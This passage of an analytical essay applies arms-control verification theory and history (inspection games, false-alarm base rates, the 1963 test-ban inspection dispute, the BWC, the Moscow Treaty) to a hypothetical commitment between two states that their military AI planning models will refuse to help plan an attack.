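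Avenhaus also models a year of lighter checks that ends with a thorough inspection certain to find any violation. The violator's gain grows each day until detection. If the penalty is larger than the gain from a whole year of cheating, the final inspection is enough to deter it, and the lighter checks only add false alarms. This reasoning fits a violation whose gains build slowly. But B would gain from a first strike within hours, and A might already be defeated by the time of the year-end inspection.

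### When most alarms are false

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that B is cheating when inspectors arrive. They detect cheating 80 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when B is complying. In 1,000 such inspections, the average results would be as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| B is cheating (50 inspections) | 40 | 10 |
| B is complying (950 inspections) | 95 | 855 |

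Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, or about 30 per cent. The inspectors are fairly accurate, but B complies so much more often than it cheats that even a modest error rate produces more false alarms than true ones.

If a second test with the same error rates also gave an alarm, the figure would rise to 77 per cent. This assumes that the two tests are independent, which they would not be if the same faulty sensor had caused both alarms. The second test also takes time. If A has two days to detect the violation and the test takes one day, A can check its evidence at most once.

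A therefore has to choose responses that it would not regret after a false alarm. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the alarm is real, a response is worth making when the loss it would prevent is more than about 3.4 times the loss it would cause. Dispersing aircraft easily meets this condition, since it uses some fuel, adds some wear and could save an air force. A strike on B's headquarters would not meet it, because seven times out of ten A would be starting a war with a country that had kept its promise.

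Better monitoring does not necessarily make alarms more convincing. O'Neill explains why in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991). A good system makes fewer mistakes, but its alarms are also easier to doubt because the other side would probably not dare to cheat. Suppose that A improves its inspections to 90 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms. If B still cheats 5 per cent of the time, an alarm is now right 49 per cent of the time. If the better inspections deter B so that it cheats only 1 per cent of the time, an alarm is right just 15 per cent of the time. A is safer in the second case, although its officials would find it harder to persuade anyone that a particular alarm was real. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, finds similar "paradoxes of information", including that countries may use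 a better verification technology less often.

False alarms also make honesty less attractive, because a government that complies may still be accused. Avenhaus adds this loss to his model. If B would lose 20 from a false accusation and faces one 10 per cent of the time, it loses 2 on average when it complies. With *G* = 10 and *L* = 40, the chance of detection that A needs rises from 0.20 to 0.24. The effect is small here, but it grows if A punishes before investigating.

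### Three inspections or seven

Governments have not used a common figure for acceptable risk. The dispute that ended hopes of a complete nuclear test ban in 1963 was partly about whether inspectors should visit the Soviet Union three times a year or seven. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors had to check in person.

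The United States first based its figures on a sampling rule of one inspection for every five unidentified tremors, according to a letter that Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation, wrote to his government (Dean, 1963, in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). Soviet scientists said there were at most 60 such tremors a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and Washington would have wanted up to 20 inspections. By November 1962, better instruments had brought Dean's figure down to between eight and ten. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, offered two or three. Dean wrote the letter because Kuznetsov later claimed that Dean himself had proposed three.

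The United States reduced its demand to seven inspections in February 1963, according to TIME's chronology. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, but the Soviet Union did not change its position. Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position".

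A rough calculation shows how likely inspectors were to detect a secret test. Suppose that 60 unidentified tremors occurred in a year, that either one or five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose tremors at random and always recognised a test when they visited the site.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single test | Chance of catching at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|
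| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 12 | 20% | 69% |

Real inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors, so all these figures are probably too low. Seven inspections would have roughly doubled the chance of catching a violator compared with three. But if it took a 20 per cent chance of being caught to deter a violator, three inspections would have been enough to deter a series of five tests, and even seven would not have deterred one test on its own. The choice between three and seven depended on how much one secret test mattered, which seismographs could not measure.

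Dean gave Kuznetsov a better argument against three inspections a year. With 12 months in the year, he said, "there would really only be one", because the United States could never let itself run out. The same logic applies in Dresher's game, where the violator is free to act once the inspector has used the last visit. In March 1963 The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, argued instead that by asking for only seven, the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few inspections.

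Neither side got its number, which is partly why the treaty that they signed that August left out underground tests.

### Two treaties without inspectors

Nine years later the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. The Senate ratified it even though American officials had judged it hard to verify throughout the negotiations, as DeSutter recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Richard Nixon had given up America's biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. His officials seem to have believed that nobody could gain much by cheating.

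Soviet leaders saw it differently and expanded a secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious, but Western governments learned the programme's scale only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted its existence in 1992.

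The Biological Weapons Convention scores only 19 out of 100 in Wan and colleagues' index of verification, compared with 59 for START. They find that treaties on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. American and Soviet negotiators could both demand intrusive inspections because the two sides had equally strong reasons to want them. According to Daley, the technology also made the convention harder to verify, since a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. AI poses a similar problem, because the same model can plan a defence or an attack.

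The United States openly accepted the risk of undetected cheating in the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which had no verification measures of its own. According to Woolf, George W. Bush's officials said it needed none because START's inspections would continue. But START was due to expire in December 2009, three years before the Moscow Treaty's limit took effect. Rumsfeld also made a stronger argument, telling the Senate that the United States no longer sized its forces to match Russia's and would reduce its own weapons whatever Russia did. A Russian violation would therefore have given the United States no reason to respond. In the formula's terms, he put *G* close to zero, so almost any chance of detection was enough. New START replaced the treaty in 2011, so nobody found out whether Russia would have met the limit.

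Nixon and Rumsfeld reasoned in much the same way, but Nixon's treaty was with a rival that wanted the weapons it had promised to give up. His case shows the risk of judging *G* by a weapon's value to oneself.

### Adequacy as a political settlement

Daley argues in his August 2026 article that neither three nor seven inspections was a technical expert's figure, and that each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Dean's letter is partial evidence against this, because the first American figures did follow from a rule about tremors. But the choice to inspect one tremor in five was also a judgement, and Kennedy's later concessions had more to do with bargaining than with seismology.

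Evidence limits what a reasonable person can claim about cheating, because instruments have known detection limits and evasion has drawbacks. Within those limits, politicians decide how much risk is tolerable, and some of them use honest doubts for other purposes. Daley takes this general point from Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist whose doctoral dissertation was *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990). Daley's example is "cavity decoupling", in which a country muffles an underground test by exploding the bomb in a very large cavity. The effect is real, but how easily a country could exploit it depended on the rock, the digging and any other traces the test would leave. Opponents of a test ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed the practical difficulties.

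A government can kill a treaty it does not want by setting a standard that the other side will refuse to meet. Krass gives an example in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his 1985 SIPRI study. Nixon told Gerard Smith, his chief negotiator in the SALT talks, to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads. Smith later wrote that Nixon must have known the Soviets were very unlikely to accept.

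The deterrence formula still depends on political judgment, because someone has to choose *G* and *L*. Two of A's officials might agree that the chance of timely detection is 25 per cent and that *L* is 40. But if one thinks *G* is 10 and the other thinks it is 20, the commitment passes for the first and fails for the second, whose threshold is 33 per cent.

Daley also argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. He draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. In 1955, for example, Dwight Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal offered to let American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's territory, which might have calmed fears of a surprise attack. But Krass notes that the United States by then had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and lacked accurate information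 about their locations, which the flights would have supplied.

Daley expects monitoring data to reveal more each year, as improving AI systems analyse old records alongside satellite images, power use and hiring. He describes a loop in which the inspected country, afraid of what its rival might infer, releases less data. The rival becomes less certain, and opponents of the agreement there demand a higher standard, which requires more intrusive access. Daley is writing about an agreement to declare very large training runs. The problem would probably be worse for B, whose planning models sit in military headquarters. A could use hourly reports from 200 machines to work out which headquarters were busy and when one had lost power, which would be useful in a war.

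Daley's remedy is "filterable" monitoring, which separates information about compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what its rival has collected. For example, B could send one combined report for all 200 machines instead of 200 separate ones. A would learn less about B's headquarters, but after an alarm it would lose warning time finding the machine that caused it. Daley concedes that nobody has shown that filtering works against a determined state. He also wants both sides to test claims about evasion together before they become committed to their positions. Scientists from several countries did this for nuclear testing, but it took two decades.

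The loop is not inevitable. Moscow eventually accepted the inspectors at Votkinsk, mainly because Gorbachev wanted an agreement. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and he expects the location of a data centre to be no more sensitive than that. A political change could therefore make current demands for access acceptable, but A and B could not count on one.

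### Whether to sign a weakly verifiable commitment

Some would advise A to reject any commitment that it cannot verify, because such a promise restrains only honest parties. DeSutter argued in The Foreign Service Journal that a government will stop developing other ways to deal with a threat if it wrongly believes the threat has gone, and that a treaty may itself tempt the other side to cheat if nobody can detect violations. Western governments in the test-ban talks also worried that a weakly controlled agreement would set a bad precedent for later ones, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats.

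This argument is more convincing for missiles than for refusals. A country that honestly destroys its missiles is weaker if its rival hides some. With refusals, A gives up only its models' help with an attack that it says it does not want, though the refusals could still harm A if they blocked a legitimate request in a crisis. DeSutter's warning about complacency is serious, but A can avoid complacency by keeping its aircraft and air defences as ready as before. Accepting weak verification can also lead to stronger verification later. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, governments strengthened nuclear inspections after the failure in Iraq.

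Others would sign because the alternative is no restraint at all. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, defended the American position on inspections by saying the risk was greater without a test ban than with one. Christian Herter, Eisenhower's last Secretary of State, had been willing to accept an "imperfect" system because it would still discourage cheating. The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin made a similar case, joking that negotiators who argued about verification before agreeing on disarmament were arguing about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Krass thinks Tsarapkin had a point, since two countries that already value an agreement have a reason to work together to protect it.

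This reasoning is weaker when there are alternatives other than no restraint, and there usually are. In 1963 Kennedy could also choose a narrower test ban, which he signed. The narrower scope had a drawback, because, as Burr and Montford note, underground testing became routine and helped both countries develop new weapons. A could still ask B to store its drones' warheads in guarded depots, which inspectors could verify, before settling for a promise about model behaviour, which inspectors could not verify. If B refuses, McNamara's argument becomes much stronger, because A would then lose little by accepting the promise, provided that it did not cut its defences in reliance on it.

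The most cautious supporters would sign only if A's security could survive a violation. Rumsfeld used this test for the Moscow Treaty, and Robert Gates's confidence in American submarines rested on the same idea. Under the formula, meeting this test also lowers the chance of detection A needs, because B gains less by cheating if A's forces can survive a first strike. With *L* at 40, the 6 per cent chance of detection from monthly inspections would not deter B if cheating gained it 10, but it would be enough if A's precautions cut the gain to about 2.5. Ships carrying mobile launchers might therefore do more to deter a violation than many extra inspections.

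One objection is that a country which is safe after a violation hardly needs the promise. John McCain said much the same about New START. But surviving an attack is still far worse than avoiding one, and refusals by B's models might prevent a war that nobody in B's government had intended. The objection is harder to answer for countries that cannot pass the test. A small state with two airfields and a much stronger neighbour cannot afford a fleet, yet it has the most to gain if its neighbour's models really do refuse to plan an invasion. Under the test, it should turn the promise down. It might do better to accept the promise, expect nothing from it, and look for an ally whose forces would survive an attack.
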